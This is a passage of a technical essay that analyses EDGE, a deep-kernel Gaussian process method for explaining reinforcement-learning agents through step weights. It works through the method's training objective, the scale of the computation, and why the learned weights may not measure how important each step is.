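Episodes are sequences, so predicting their returns requires a network with memory. *Learning Scalable Deep Kernels with Recurrent Structure* (Al-Shedivat, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) used an LSTM inside the kernel. The LSTM turns a whole sequence into one vector, its last hidden state, and a Gaussian process predicts the target from that vector. The paper applied this model to tasks such as predicting the position of the car in front of a self-driving car. A model like this could predict returns, but it doesn't give each time step a number that could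 be read as an explanation. EDGE keeps the recurrent network inside the kernel and applies the Gaussian process to every step.

### From a recording to a value for each step

EDGE first compresses each state and action with small encoder networks. For Pong, the state encoder has four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in images. A recurrent network then goes through the episode and outputs a step embedding $h_t$ at each step. Each step embedding is a vector of $q$ numbers, with $q = 4$ in Pong and $q = 8$ in the two games with simulated human-like bodies. Another small network turns the last step embedding, $h_T$, into an episode embedding $e$, also of length $q$.

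As in AIRS, the recurrent network has memory, so in the key-and-lamp game the embedding of the walk at step 2 could record whether the agent took the key at step 1. EDGE computes $e$ from the last embedding because it can summarise the whole episode.

Two Gaussian processes then assign a value to each step. One compares steps by their step embeddings, and the other compares episodes by their episode embeddings. EDGE adds them:

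$$f = \alpha_t f_t + \alpha_e f_e, \qquad k = \alpha_t^2\, k_t(h, h') + \alpha_e^2\, k_e(e, e')$$

The subscripts $t$ and $e$ on $\alpha$, $f$ and $k$ stand for "time step" and "episode". Training sets the sizes of $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_e$. Both $k_t$ and $k_e$ are squared-exponential kernels.

Suppose that $\alpha_t^2 = \alpha_e^2 = 0.5$ and that the network gives the walk the same step embedding in both episodes of the key game but places the two episode embeddings far apart. The covariance between the two walks is then $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. The walk and the lamp in the winning episode have the same episode embedding, so if their step embeddings are at distance 1, their covariance is $0.5 \times 0.607 + 0.5 \times 1 \approx 0.80$. These two different events have a higher covariance than the two walks because they happened in the same episode.

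### The layer that contains the explanation

The Gaussian process gives each episode $i$ a row of $T$ values, $F^{(i)}$, with one value per step. When the return is a continuous number, a linear layer turns the row into a prediction:

$$y_i = F^{(i)} w^\top + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The vector $w$ contains the step weights. Guo and colleagues call the $K$ steps with the highest weights critical.

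If the result is a win or a loss, EDGE has one row of weights for each class and uses a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

$$p(y_i = k) = \frac{\exp\!\big(F^{(i)} W_k^\top\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\!\big(F^{(i)} W_j^\top\big)}$$

For a 200-step game, $W$ therefore has two rows of 200 numbers, one for winning and one for losing. Guo and colleagues describe these rows as two global explanations. Only the difference between the rows affects the probabilities.

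EDGE's design resembles the one in *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2016), which also puts Gaussian processes on top of a neural network and feeds their outputs through a linear layer and a softmax. In that paper's image classifiers, each Gaussian process handles one output feature of the network, and the linear layer mixes features. EDGE's linear layer mixes time steps instead, so a person can read its weights as a timeline.

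Guo and colleagues deliberately put the interpretable part of EDGE, its weights, at the end of the model. In an attention model, the weights multiply the input, and a second network can then process the weighted input in ways the weights don't show. In EDGE, only noise or the softmax comes after the weights. However, what comes before the weights can still make them hard to interpret. The episode component $f_e$ has the same value at every step of an episode, so it adds $\alpha_e f_e(e)$ times the sum of the weights to the prediction, and the individual weights don't show which steps that part came from.

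### Replacing 4.3 million inputs with 100

Every time step of every recorded episode is an input to the Gaussian process. For Pong, Guo and colleagues trained on 21,500 episodes of 200 steps, or 4.3 million inputs. The matrix $K_{XX}$ would have about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ entries and take up 74 terabytes at four bytes each. The standard method for inverting a matrix with $n$ rows would need on the order of $n^3$ operations, here about $8 \times 10^{19}$, every time training changed the network. The paper gives the number of operations as $O(NT^3)$ for $N$ episodes of $T$ steps, but the matrix has $NT$ rows, so the number is $O((NT)^3)$. For Pong, this is larger by a factor of 21,500 squared, or about 460 million.

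The formulas for the mean and covariance also assume Gaussian noise around the measured values. A win or loss modeled with a softmax doesn't fit this assumption, so no exact formula exists even for a small dataset.

Inducing points solve the size problem. They are $M$ learned inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_M$ that stand in for the full data and don't have to match any recorded step. Each is a vector of $2q$ numbers (eight in Pong), half of them a step embedding and half an episode embedding. *Guided Deep Kernel Learning* (2023) notes that placing the points among the network's outputs, as EDGE does, makes training much easier than placing them in the original input space.

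Let $u$ be the vector of the function's values at the inducing points. Given $u$, the values at the recorded steps follow the same conditioning rule as before. With $A = K_{XZ} K_{ZZ}^{-1}$, their mean and covariance are

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid u] = A\,u, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(f \mid u) = K_{XX} - A\,K_{ZX}$$

With a single inducing point at distance 1 and $u = 1$, this again gives a mean of 0.607 and a variance of 0.632. The only matrix to invert is now $K_{ZZ}$, which has $M$ rows. Inverting it takes about a million operations in Pong, where EDGE uses 100 inducing points, and about 216 million in the larger models, where it uses 600. Training also uses only 40 episodes at a time. In Pong, these contain 8,000 steps, so the matrix of covariances between the steps and the 100 inducing points has 800,000 entries.

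The approximation works only if a few hundred points can represent the variety of the recorded steps. Guo and colleagues tested this in one game, Kick-And-Defend, with between 200 and 1,000 points. Accuracy improved as they added points, but they considered 600 enough, and training with 600 took 13.9% longer than with 200. They didn't run this test on Pong, where they used only 100 points.

### What the training maximises

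The data don't include the values $u$ at the inducing points, so EDGE has to learn them. It assumes that they have a Gaussian distribution $q(u) = \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$ and adjusts the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. This method, called variational inference, uses a simple distribution to approximate one that is too hard to compute. In the one-point example, if the inducing value has variance $s$ under $q$, the variance of $f$ at distance 1 is $0.632 + 0.368\,s$. The 0.632 remains even when $u$ is known exactly ($s = 0$).

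Since the marginal likelihood is also too hard to compute, EDGE maximises a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm. This quantity is the evidence lower bound:

$$\log p(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(f)}\big[\log p(y \mid f)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big[q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big]$$

The first term measures how well the model predicts the recorded returns, averaged over the values of $f$ that $q$ considers plausible. For continuous returns, it has an exact formula. Apart from constants and the noise variance, it comes down to the following penalty for each episode:

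$$\big(y_i - \nu^{(i)} w^\top\big)^2 + w\, \Sigma_f^{(i)} w^\top$$

Here $\nu^{(i)}$ contains the average values of $f$ at the episode's steps, and $\Sigma_f^{(i)}$ contains their covariances. The first part is the ordinary squared error. The second part is the variance of the prediction, so the model pays for being uncertain even when its average prediction is right. (The supplement to the paper also multiplies the squared errors by the number of episodes, which the density of a Gaussian doesn't call for.)

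The second term of the bound is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q(u)$ has moved from $p(u)$, the distribution before any data. Wilson, Hu and colleagues describe it as a regulariser, a penalty that discourages overfitting. With one inducing point, it equals $\tfrac12(s + \mu^2 - 1 - \ln s)$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and variance of $q(u)$. The penalty is 0 for a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is 1.20 for a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1, and rises to 2.31 if the variance narrows to 0.01. Greater certainty therefore improves the bound only if it makes the recorded returns sufficiently more probable.

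The gap between the bound and $\log p(y)$ is the KL divergence from the approximate distribution of $f$ and $u$ to the true one, so raising the bound with the rest of the model fixed makes the approximation better. But EDGE trains the networks, kernels and step weights at the same time, and a higher bound only guarantees that the marginal likelihood is at least that high. The settings that maximise the bound need not maximise the marginal likelihood, although Guo and colleagues say they automatically do.

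An implementation has to deal with a few more things:

The exact marginal likelihood depends on one large matrix that couples all the data. The first term of the bound, however, is a sum over episodes, so a small random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. EDGE can therefore train by stochastic gradient descent, like an ordinary neural network.

EDGE whitens $u$ by writing $u = Lv$, where $LL^\top = K_{ZZ}$, and learns a distribution for $v$. Under the prior, the entries of $v$ are independent with variance 1, and this stays true as the kernel changes during training.

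**Sampling for wins and losses.** With a softmax, the first term has no exact formula, and EDGE estimates it from random samples. It draws a vector $\epsilon$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers and computes

$$f = \mu_f + L_f\, \epsilon, \qquad L_f L_f^\top = \Sigma_f$$

where $\mu_f$ and $\Sigma_f$ are the mean and covariance of $f$ under $q$. In the one-point example with a known $u$, the mean is 0.607 and the standard deviation is 0.795, so $\epsilon = 1$ gives $f = 1.40$ and $\epsilon = -1$ gives $f = -0.19$. EDGE passes each sample through the linear layer and the softmax, and averages the log-probabilities of the results that actually occurred. Writing the sample this way keeps all the randomness in $\epsilon$, so the training algorithm can still compute how a small change in the mean or covariance would affect the result. Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who sampled the inducing values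 instead, found that a single sample per update was enough.

**The lasso penalty.** EDGE also adds a lasso penalty, $\lambda \sum_t |w_t|$, which pushes unneeded step weights towards zero so that fewer steps stand out. In the linear model of the key game, the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.9. Setting the weights of the walk and the door to 0 reduces this sum to 1 without changing the predictions, so the lasso would remove these two steps. It doesn't determine how to divide the remaining weight between the key and the lamp, because every division gives the same penalty.

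The penalty in EDGE can also be lowered without changing the predictions or the bound. If all the step weights halve while $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_e$ double, the penalty halves. Guo and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 0.1 in Kick-And-Defend and saw little effect on accuracy. They recommend a fairly large $\lambda$ because the explanations generally scored better that way.

### Predictions and their uncertainty

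Once trained, EDGE can predict the return of a new episode. For a continuous return, the prediction is Gaussian with

$$\text{mean} = \nu_* w^\top, \qquad \text{variance} = w\, \Sigma_* w^\top + \sigma^2$$

where $\nu_*$ and $\Sigma_*$ are the mean and covariance of $f$ at the steps of the new episode. The covariances matter here. Suppose that only the key and the lamp have nonzero weights, 0.6 and 0.4, and that $f$ has a variance of 0.1 at each of them. If the two values are independent, they contribute $0.36 \times 0.1 + 0.16 \times 0.1 = 0.052$ to the variance of the prediction. If they always move together, they contribute 0.1.

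For a win or a loss, EDGE draws several samples of $f$, computes the softmax probabilities for each, and averages them.

Guo and colleagues list this access to uncertainty as an advantage of Gaussian processes over ordinary networks. But the variance covers only the noise and the uncertainty about $f$. The step weights are single estimates, and the paper leaves their uncertainty to future work. The embedding networks are also deterministic, so the model does not account for uncertainty about the embeddings. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) describes deterministic networks as a practical advantage of deep kernels, since a prediction needs only one pass through the network. According to *Guided Deep Kernel Learning*, deep kernels overfit most on small datasets but can make overconfident predictions on large ones too.

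EDGE's software also includes an approximation that takes less computation and keeps only the uncertainty about $u$. In the one-point example, it would drop the 0.632 and leave $0.368\,s$. If $u$ were known exactly, the model's uncertainty about $f$ at distance 1 would then be zero.

### The five games

Guo and colleagues tested EDGE on five games, using agents that others had trained. They collected the episodes by running each agent with different random seeds.

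| Game | State | Steps | Training episodes | Test episodes | Task | Inducing points | $\lambda$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 80 × 80 image | 200 | 21,500 | 1,880 | Win or loss | 100 | 0.1 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 380 numbers | 200 | 31,900 | 2,000 | Win or loss | 600 | 0.01 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 380 numbers | 200 | 31,500 | 2,000 | Win or loss | 600 | 0.01 |
| CartPole | 4 numbers | 200 | 29,500 | 4,200 | Regression | 100 | 0.01 |
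| Pendulum | 3 numbers | 100 | 28,000 | 4,000 | Regression | 600 | 0.01 |

You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend are two-player games in the MuJoCo physics simulator. EDGE explains the runner, who tries to get past a blocker in the first game, and the kicker, who tries to score against a goalkeeper in the second. CartPole and Pendulum are simple single-player control tasks that give a reward at every step.

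The three games in the main paper are win-or-loss tasks, so their explanations come from the softmax version. The linear formula for the return applies only to CartPole and Pendulum, which appear in the supplement.

The step counts in the table are padded lengths. Each of the model's weights belongs to a fixed position in the episode, so episodes of a game must all have the same length, and Guo and colleagues padded them to make this so. In an episode that ended early, the last weights apply to padding.

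Guo and colleagues say that EDGE adds only a small training overhead compared with other return predictors, which is true in Pong but not in Kick-And-Defend or CartPole. One pass through the training data took 7 minutes 20 seconds in Pong, against 6 minutes 49 seconds for a recurrent network with attention. It took 3 minutes 8 seconds against 1 minute 55 seconds in Kick-And-Defend (63% longer), and 104 seconds against 32 in CartPole (more than three times as long). Training took 100 passes in Pong and 200 in the other two games, so EDGE needed about 12 hours in total for Pong, 10 for Kick-And-Defend and 6 for CartPole. Reading an explanation off the trained model takes a few thousandths of a second at most.

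### Explaining a single episode

Since the step weights are a global explanation, Guo and colleagues suggest two ways to get a local one.

The simpler one uses the step kernel $k_t$. The investigator takes the steps with the highest global weights, finds the other steps in the chosen episode that correlate strongly with them, and presents the group as the explanation. Suppose that step 1 has the highest weight in the key game, and that in the winning episode its kernel value is 0.9 with the lamp and 0.3 with the walk. The local explanation would then consist of steps 1 and 3. In another episode, different kernel values could add other steps, but step 1 would always be part of the explanation.

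The reasoning is that highly correlated steps tend to affect the result together. But a high kernel value shows only that the recurrent network gave the two steps similar embeddings. That could happen because the steps are next to each other in time, or because one predicts the other, as the key predicts the lamp. Guo and colleagues don't say how high the correlation has to be. Their fidelity tests in the main paper use only the global weights, so those tests give no evidence about whether the added steps matter.

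Guo and colleagues plot the correlations for some episodes. In losing episodes, the strong correlations tend to fall in the last few steps, while in winning episodes they are more scattered. They also plot the episode kernel $k_e$ for 40 episodes of each game. In Pong and Kick-And-Defend, the episodes form two clusters, one of wins and one of losses. You-Shall-Not-Pass has more clusters, each almost entirely wins or almost entirely losses. Guo and colleagues find this surprising and take it as confirmation that the model captures what episodes have in common. However, the episode embedding comes from the end of the recording and is trained to predict wins and losses, so a model that predicts the result well could be expected to separate the two.

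The other way to explain a single episode is a variant called EDGE_x, which replaces the constant weights with a small neural network. For each step, EDGE_x adds up all $2q$ entries of the step and episode embeddings to get one number. The network takes the episode's $T$ numbers as input, passes them through a hidden layer of $T$ units, and outputs a weight for every step and class. For a game with 200 steps and two classes, the network has about 120,000 parameters, which replace the 400 constant weights.

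Adding up the entries loses a lot of information. The vectors $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 0)$ have the same sum, so the network that computes the weights can't tell them apart. It also gives the weights much more freedom to vary from one episode to the next, which Guo and colleagues limit with a penalty. They add a small random disturbance $\epsilon_c$ to the input $C'$ of the weight network $\omega$ and penalise the change in its output:

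$$\mathcal{L}_e = \big\lVert \omega(C') - \omega(C' + \epsilon_c) \big\rVert_1$$

This has the same purpose as the penalty in AIRS.

EDGE_x was slightly less accurate than EDGE in both MuJoCo games, which Guo and colleagues think is due to overfitting. They applied EDGE_x only to win-or-loss tasks, because weights that depend on the episode would make the exact formula for continuous returns much more complicated or even impossible to compute. The only local explanations for CartPole and Pendulum are therefore based on correlations.

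## What the learned step weights mean

Guo and colleagues interpret the weight $w_t$ as the importance of step $t$, arguing that the coefficients of a linear regression "reflect the importance of each input entity". But the inputs to EDGE's regression are values that a Gaussian process computes from recurrent embeddings, not the steps themselves. The same step number can also correspond to quite different events in two episodes.

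### The same position in every episode

A constant $w$ gives step 57 the same weight in every episode, which makes sense only if step 57 plays the same role each time. For example, three games of Pong might last 60, 120 and 200 steps, with the two shorter games padded at the end to 200. If the agent misses the ball three steps before each game ends, the misses happen at steps 57, 117 and 197.

| Length | Step 57 | Step 117 | Step 197 |
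| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | The agent misses | Padding | Padding |
| 120 | Ordinary play | The agent misses | Padding |
| 200 | Ordinary play | Ordinary play | The agent misses |

The miss loses all three games, but it has no weight of its own because the model assigns weights to step numbers. A high weight on step 57 fits the first game but falls on an ordinary moment in the other two. Padding at the start would put every miss at position 197, but then the opening move would fall at position 141, 81 or 1. Constant weights can therefore describe only events that happen at a fixed distance from the episode's start or its end. This follows from the model's equations, but Guo and colleagues, who pad episodes to process them in batches, don't report a test of it.

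The padding can also help to predict the return. In the standard version of CartPole, the agent earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up, so the return equals the length of the episode. A predictor whose $f$ is 1 at real steps and 0 at padding, with all weights equal to 1, would predict the return exactly without singling out any step.

In EDGE's defence, one agent's games tend to be alike. Guo and colleagues point out, when they discuss repairing an agent, that its games usually start from similar states and follow the same policy. This argument is fair for the first steps of a game but weaker by step 150, when small differences have had time to grow.

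Their correlation-based local explanation doesn't solve the problem. If step 57 has the highest weight because the agent often misses there, then in the 120-step game the method starts from step 57, a moment of ordinary play, and looks for similar moments. The kernel can also compare steps from different episodes, so an investigator could instead take step 57 from the 60-step game and search the 120-step game for its closest match, which might be the miss at step 117.

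EDGE_x, the variant with a weight network, lets the weights differ between episodes. But the network has a separate input for each position, so it would have to learn separately that a miss matters at steps 57, 117 and 197. Guo and colleagues also found its fidelity to the agent slightly lower than EDGE's. AIRS handles this better because it computes every weight with the same small network, whatever the position. If the agent misses at step 117 instead of step 57 and the embedding is similar, step 117 gets a similar weight to the one step 57 would have had.

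### Coefficients and contributions

As in the linear model of the key game, each step adds its weight times its value, $w_t f_t$, to the prediction. These are invented numbers for three steps of two episodes.

| Step | $w_t$ | $f_t$ in A | $f_t$ in B | $w_t f_t$ in A | $w_t f_t$ in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 57 | 0.3 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
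| 120 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Sum | | | | 1.09 | −0.51 |

Step 10 has the highest weight, but it adds 0.09 to both predictions and so can't explain why one is 1.60 higher than the other. Step 57 accounts for 0.90 of the gap. Step 120 accounts for the remaining 0.70, although it has the lowest weight.

A step like step 10 could easily earn a high weight in EDGE. The regression equation has no constant term, so unless someone centres the returns on zero first, some of the steps have to supply their average. A step whose value never changes does this well. (This too is a deduction from the equation, not a reported result.)

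Statisticians have long used additive models, which predict by summing one function of each input, and they usually don't measure an input's importance by its coefficient. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes scores that measure how much each term varies over the data. One is a term's average distance from its mean. For the two episodes in the table, this score is 0 for step 10, 0.45 for step 57 and 0.35 for step 120. Computing it from a trained EDGE model would take almost no extra work.

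EDGE has a partial defence. Its squared-exponential kernel equals 1 between any input and itself, so before training the value at every step has the same variance, $\alpha_t^2 + \alpha_e^2$. The linear model that AIRS starts from has no such common scale. But once EDGE has learned from the returns, its values may vary far more at one step than at another. The two readings do agree in some models. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), a system that traces synthetic face images to their source, weights three steps of a process, and its weights closely track the steps' shares of the output. A single plot would show whether the two readings agree in EDGE.

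In win-or-loss games the weights are also ambiguous, because only the difference between the winning row and the losing row affects the prediction. If the difference at some step is 0.8, the winning and losing weights could be $(0.8, 0)$, $(0.4, -0.4)$ or $(0, -0.8)$. All three pairs give the same predictions and the same lasso penalty, $0.8\lambda$. The step could have the largest weight in the winning row with the first pair and look irrelevant to winning with the third. An investigator can avoid the ambiguity by ranking steps by the difference between the rows.

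### Steps that only cancel noise

Switching from weights to contributions doesn't help with a step that the model uses only to clean up another step. In a variant of the key-and-lamp game, the agent has a light sensor and daylight comes in through a window. At step 3 the sensor reads the lamp plus the daylight, $f_3 = \ell + d$, and at step 2, during the walk, it reads the daylight alone, $f_2 = d$. The lamp still matches the return, so the perfect predictor is

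$$\hat{y} = f_3 - f_2 = \ell$$

The walk has a weight of −1, the same magnitude as the lamp's. Its contribution, $-d$, varies from episode to episode, so it also scores high on the measure of spread. Yet the daylight during the walk is unrelated to the result.

Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the same two-variable example in general form. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) recounts a proof that even the best possible linear model must give the suppressor a nonzero weight whenever it correlates with the noise in the useful variable, so more data or better training wouldn't remove that weight. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the point from linear models to additive ones. These papers deal with input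 features, not time steps, but the same algebra applies to EDGE's last layer because it is also a linear model. A suppressor is possible in EDGE but not certain, because a recurrent network could also subtract the daylight before the last layer, and the walk would then need no weight.

The remedy for linear models is to replace the weight with a covariance. Clark and colleagues give the formula, which for a step would be

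$$a_t = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_t, \hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}$$

If the daylight is independent of the lamp, $a_2 = 0$ and $a_3 = 1$, as desired. AIRS's correlation filter relies on a similar idea. But the covariance has its own weakness, because it gives a high score to everything that varies with the result and so would rate the key and the lamp equally.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, object that scoring one variable at a time misses combinations. Their example, the product of two independent coin flips coded 0 and 1, doesn't show this, because changing either flip from 0 to 1 raises the expected product from 0 to 0.5. An exclusive-or does show it. If the return is 1 when exactly one of two independent, fair coin flips lands heads, and 0 otherwise, neither flip covaries with the return, though together they determine it. Martin and Haufe's solution requires knowing which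 variables cause which, and they argue that any method based only on observed data needs that knowledge too.

### What the episode component does to the weights

Because EDGE's episode component $f_e$ is the same at every step of an episode, it comes out of the weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = \alpha_t \sum_{t} w_t f_t(h_t) \;+\; \alpha_e f_e(e) \sum_{t} w_t$$

(In $\alpha_t$ and $f_t$, the $t$ is a label, not the index of the sum.) This is EDGE's prediction equation rearranged, and Guo and colleagues don't discuss what follows from it. The second term depends on the weights only through their total, so moving weight from one step to another doesn't change it.

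Suppose that in the key game $\alpha_e f_e$ is 1 for winning episodes and 0 for losing ones, and that the step component adds nothing. Any four weights that add up to 1 then predict every return correctly, so all the weight could be on the key or all of it on the walk. The lasso penalty is also the same for all such weights, as long as they have the same sign. It rules out only solutions with mixed signs, such as weights of 2 and −1, for which the penalty is $3\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$.

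This extreme case may not be far-fetched, since in Pong and Kick-And-Defend the episode kernel alone separated wins from losses.

The training objective isn't completely indifferent, because it also penalises the variance of the prediction, and the step component adds variance as long as $\alpha_t$ is above zero. Take three steps, of which the first two have the same embedding and the third a very different one. If the step component has learned nothing from the returns, the variance it adds is proportional to

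$$(w_1 + w_2)^2 + w_3^2$$

If the weights sum to 1, this quantity is smallest when $w_3 = 0.5$ and the first two weights sum to 0.5. If those two are equal, the third step has twice the weight of either. It would then rank first among the critical steps because its embedding is unusual, even though the step component carries no information about the result.

Some evidence suggests that the step weights aren't arbitrary. When Guo and colleagues replaced the agent's actions at the most heavily weighted positions with random ones, its win rate in Pong fell much further than when they did the same at positions chosen by other methods, although EDGE's lead was small in the two MuJoCo games. They didn't publish the learned values of $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_e$, which would show how much of the prediction each component supplies. Shuffling a trained model's step weights would directly test whether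 their placement matters, since it means little if the predictions stay about as accurate.

It would be better still to give the episode component its own coefficient outside the weighted sum. If the steps weren't needed for the prediction, the lasso would then push their weights toward zero, and the investigator would see that the step weights had nothing to explain.

The general problem is known from additive models. Zhang and colleagues show it with simulated data in which seven variables depend on each other and three of them, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, appear in the formula for the target. A model with those three inputs had an error of 0.528. Replacing $X_5$ with $X_3$, which influences $X_5$ but isn't in the formula, raised the error only to 0.539. Based on accuracy alone, either set could be considered the important variables. When Zhang and colleagues penalised correlations between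 a model's terms, the terms became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly.

### Early events and late weights

As in AIRS, a late step can get the credit for an early one, because the embedding $h_t$ also describes earlier steps. Let $x_s$ be the encoded state and action at step $s$. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change at that step is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_s} = \alpha_t \sum_{t \ge s} w_t \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial h_t} \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_s} + \alpha_e \Big(\sum_t w_t\Big) \frac{\partial f_e}{\partial e} \frac{\partial e}{\partial x_s}$$

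The weight $w_s$ appears in one term of the first sum, next to the weights of all later steps. $w_s$ can be zero even when step $s$ determines the prediction.

Even a high weight on step 1 may reflect something that happened later in the episode. The episode component brings information from the end of the episode into the value at step 1, and $w_1$ multiplies that value. Without this component, at step 1 a network that reads forwards would have no information about later steps, so a high weight there would have to reflect something that had already happened.

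These are deductions from the equations, but researchers have found the same difficulty with attention, which also puts weights on recurrent embeddings. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that after a recurrent network has read a sentence, the weight on a word's hidden state applies to the word in its context, not to the word alone. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of importance, one based on gradients and the other on leaving words out, and found only weak and inconsistent agreement.

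Information also moves towards the end of the sequence. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) trained a model with equal weights on all positions. After long training, the hidden state at the last position had the highest score for the correct answer, because information about the keyword had spread to other hidden states. Checking for this with gradients can also be misleading. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports that gradients in an LSTM tend to vanish for early steps, so only the last few steps look important.

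*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) offers the most useful reply. It erased hidden states in descending order of attention weight until the model's decision changed. In an ordinary LSTM, states with low weights still significantly affected the decision. In LSTMs trained to make their hidden states more different from each other, the weights ranked the states' importance more faithfully, and shuffling the weights changed the output significantly. Penalizing similarity between EDGE's embeddings might make its weights easier to interpret, but these experiments didn't test a Gaussian process or a game.

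Many applied papers still treat the weight on a hidden state as the importance of the corresponding time step. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) estimates how long a machine will keep running. It turns the weights on 30 hidden states into a heatmap of the 30 operating cycles, even though its network reads the sequence in both directions and each state can reflect all 30 cycles. *Multi-Step Forecasting of Grape Berry Temperature based on LSTM Model* (2026) first describes each weight as the importance of a hidden state, then describes the model as focusing on the important time steps, which doesn't follow from the first description.

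*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) interprets weights more carefully. It treats attention weights inside a transformer as a sign of which earlier steps contribute to the current representation, and the separate weights that pool the final states as a more direct description of the prediction.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a transformer could one day process the episodes, with a Gaussian process on top. This wouldn't tie a weight to its own step either. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that from the eighth layer of a language model onwards, the hidden state at a word's position could no longer be interpreted in terms of that word. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) notes that these states sometimes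 encode information from far away in the text. The paper's method for tracing that information to its source gave too much credit to the most recent word.

### Weights without error bars

A narrow distribution for the return doesn't imply that EDGE's weights are reliable, as a calculation with the key game shows. Let the only inputs be the key and the lamp, which always match, so that the data require $w_1 + w_3 = 1$ and nothing else. Suppose that before seeing any data, each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Conditioning on the sum gives

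$$w_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0.5,\; 0.5)$$

and the same for $w_3$. The prediction has no uncertainty at all, while the weight of the key could plausibly be anything from about −0.9 to 1.9.

Guo and colleagues' model, EDGE, gives a single number for each weight. They propose placing a prior on the parameters and sampling from the resulting distribution, which is a good idea. The prior that corresponds to the lasso has density proportional to $e^{-\lambda(|w_1| + |w_3|)}$. Along the line $w_1 + w_3 = 1$, this density is constant for $w_1$ between 0 and 1 and falls off outside that range. Samples from a Bayesian EDGE would therefore show that the recordings don't determine how to divide the credit between the key and the lamp, whereas the current model gives one division as if it were a finding. The weights would still be coefficients at fixed positions, so sampling would show how uncertain they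 are but wouldn't make them measures of importance.

EDGE's perfect stability score doesn't show whether retraining the model would produce the same weights, because the test disturbs the input and constant weights don't depend on the input. An investigator would learn more by training the model several times, from different random starts and on different samples of episodes. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend showing experts a collection of equally good additive models instead of a single one. If the key has a weight of 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in the next, and both models predict equally well, neither number is a property of the agent.

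## Accuracy and interpretability

A return predictor is readable only because its designer restricted its form, which may make it less accurate than an unrestricted model. The loss of accuracy depends on the game and the restriction.

### An agent with two chances

Suppose that an agent gets two chances to score in every episode and that scoring once is enough. Let $x_1 = 1$ if it takes the first chance and 0 otherwise, and define $x_2$ in the same way for the second. The return is $y = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$. If the four possible cases are equally likely, the best linear fit by least squares is

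$$\hat{y} = 0.25 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Return | Prediction | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | +0.25 |

The prediction is off by 0.25 in every case, so the mean squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance of the returns. The explanation is also wrong. The coefficients assign half a point to each chance, but the second chance is worth a full point if the agent missed the first and nothing otherwise.

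An interaction term removes the error:

$$\hat{y} = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$$

The first chance no longer has a single number, because when the agent takes both chances, the three terms are 1, 1 and −1, and the formula doesn't assign the −1 to either chance. An episode of 200 steps has 19,900 pairs of steps, each of which could need such a term, and larger groups of steps can also interact.

Other readable models fit this game perfectly. A decision tree with three leaves can predict 1 if the agent took the first chance, 1 if it missed the first but took the second, and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum can also be exact if its inputs can depend on earlier steps. Let $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = x_2(1 - x_1)$, so that the second chance counts only after a miss. Then $\hat{y} = f_1 + f_2$, with both weights equal to 1. The recurrent networks in AIRS and EDGE make this kind of solution possible, but the interaction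 is inside $f_2$, so someone who reads only the weights won't see it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes the exchange between accuracy and simplicity as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{f} \;\; \text{share of examples misclassified by } f \;+\; \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra term has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. In the game with two chances, whether the interaction term is worth including depends on the error measure. If a prediction above 0.5 counts as a success, the linear fit already classifies all four cases correctly, so the interaction term is never worth including. With squared error instead of misclassification, the term is worth including for any $\lambda$ below 0.0625.

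### How accurately EDGE predicts

Guo and colleagues report classification accuracy for their three win-or-loss games. They compare EDGE and EDGE_x (the variant whose weights differ between episodes) with a plain recurrent network, a recurrent network with attention, and a rationale network, which selects some steps and predicts from them.

| Game | Plain recurrent network | Attention | Rationale network | EDGE | EDGE_x |
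| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
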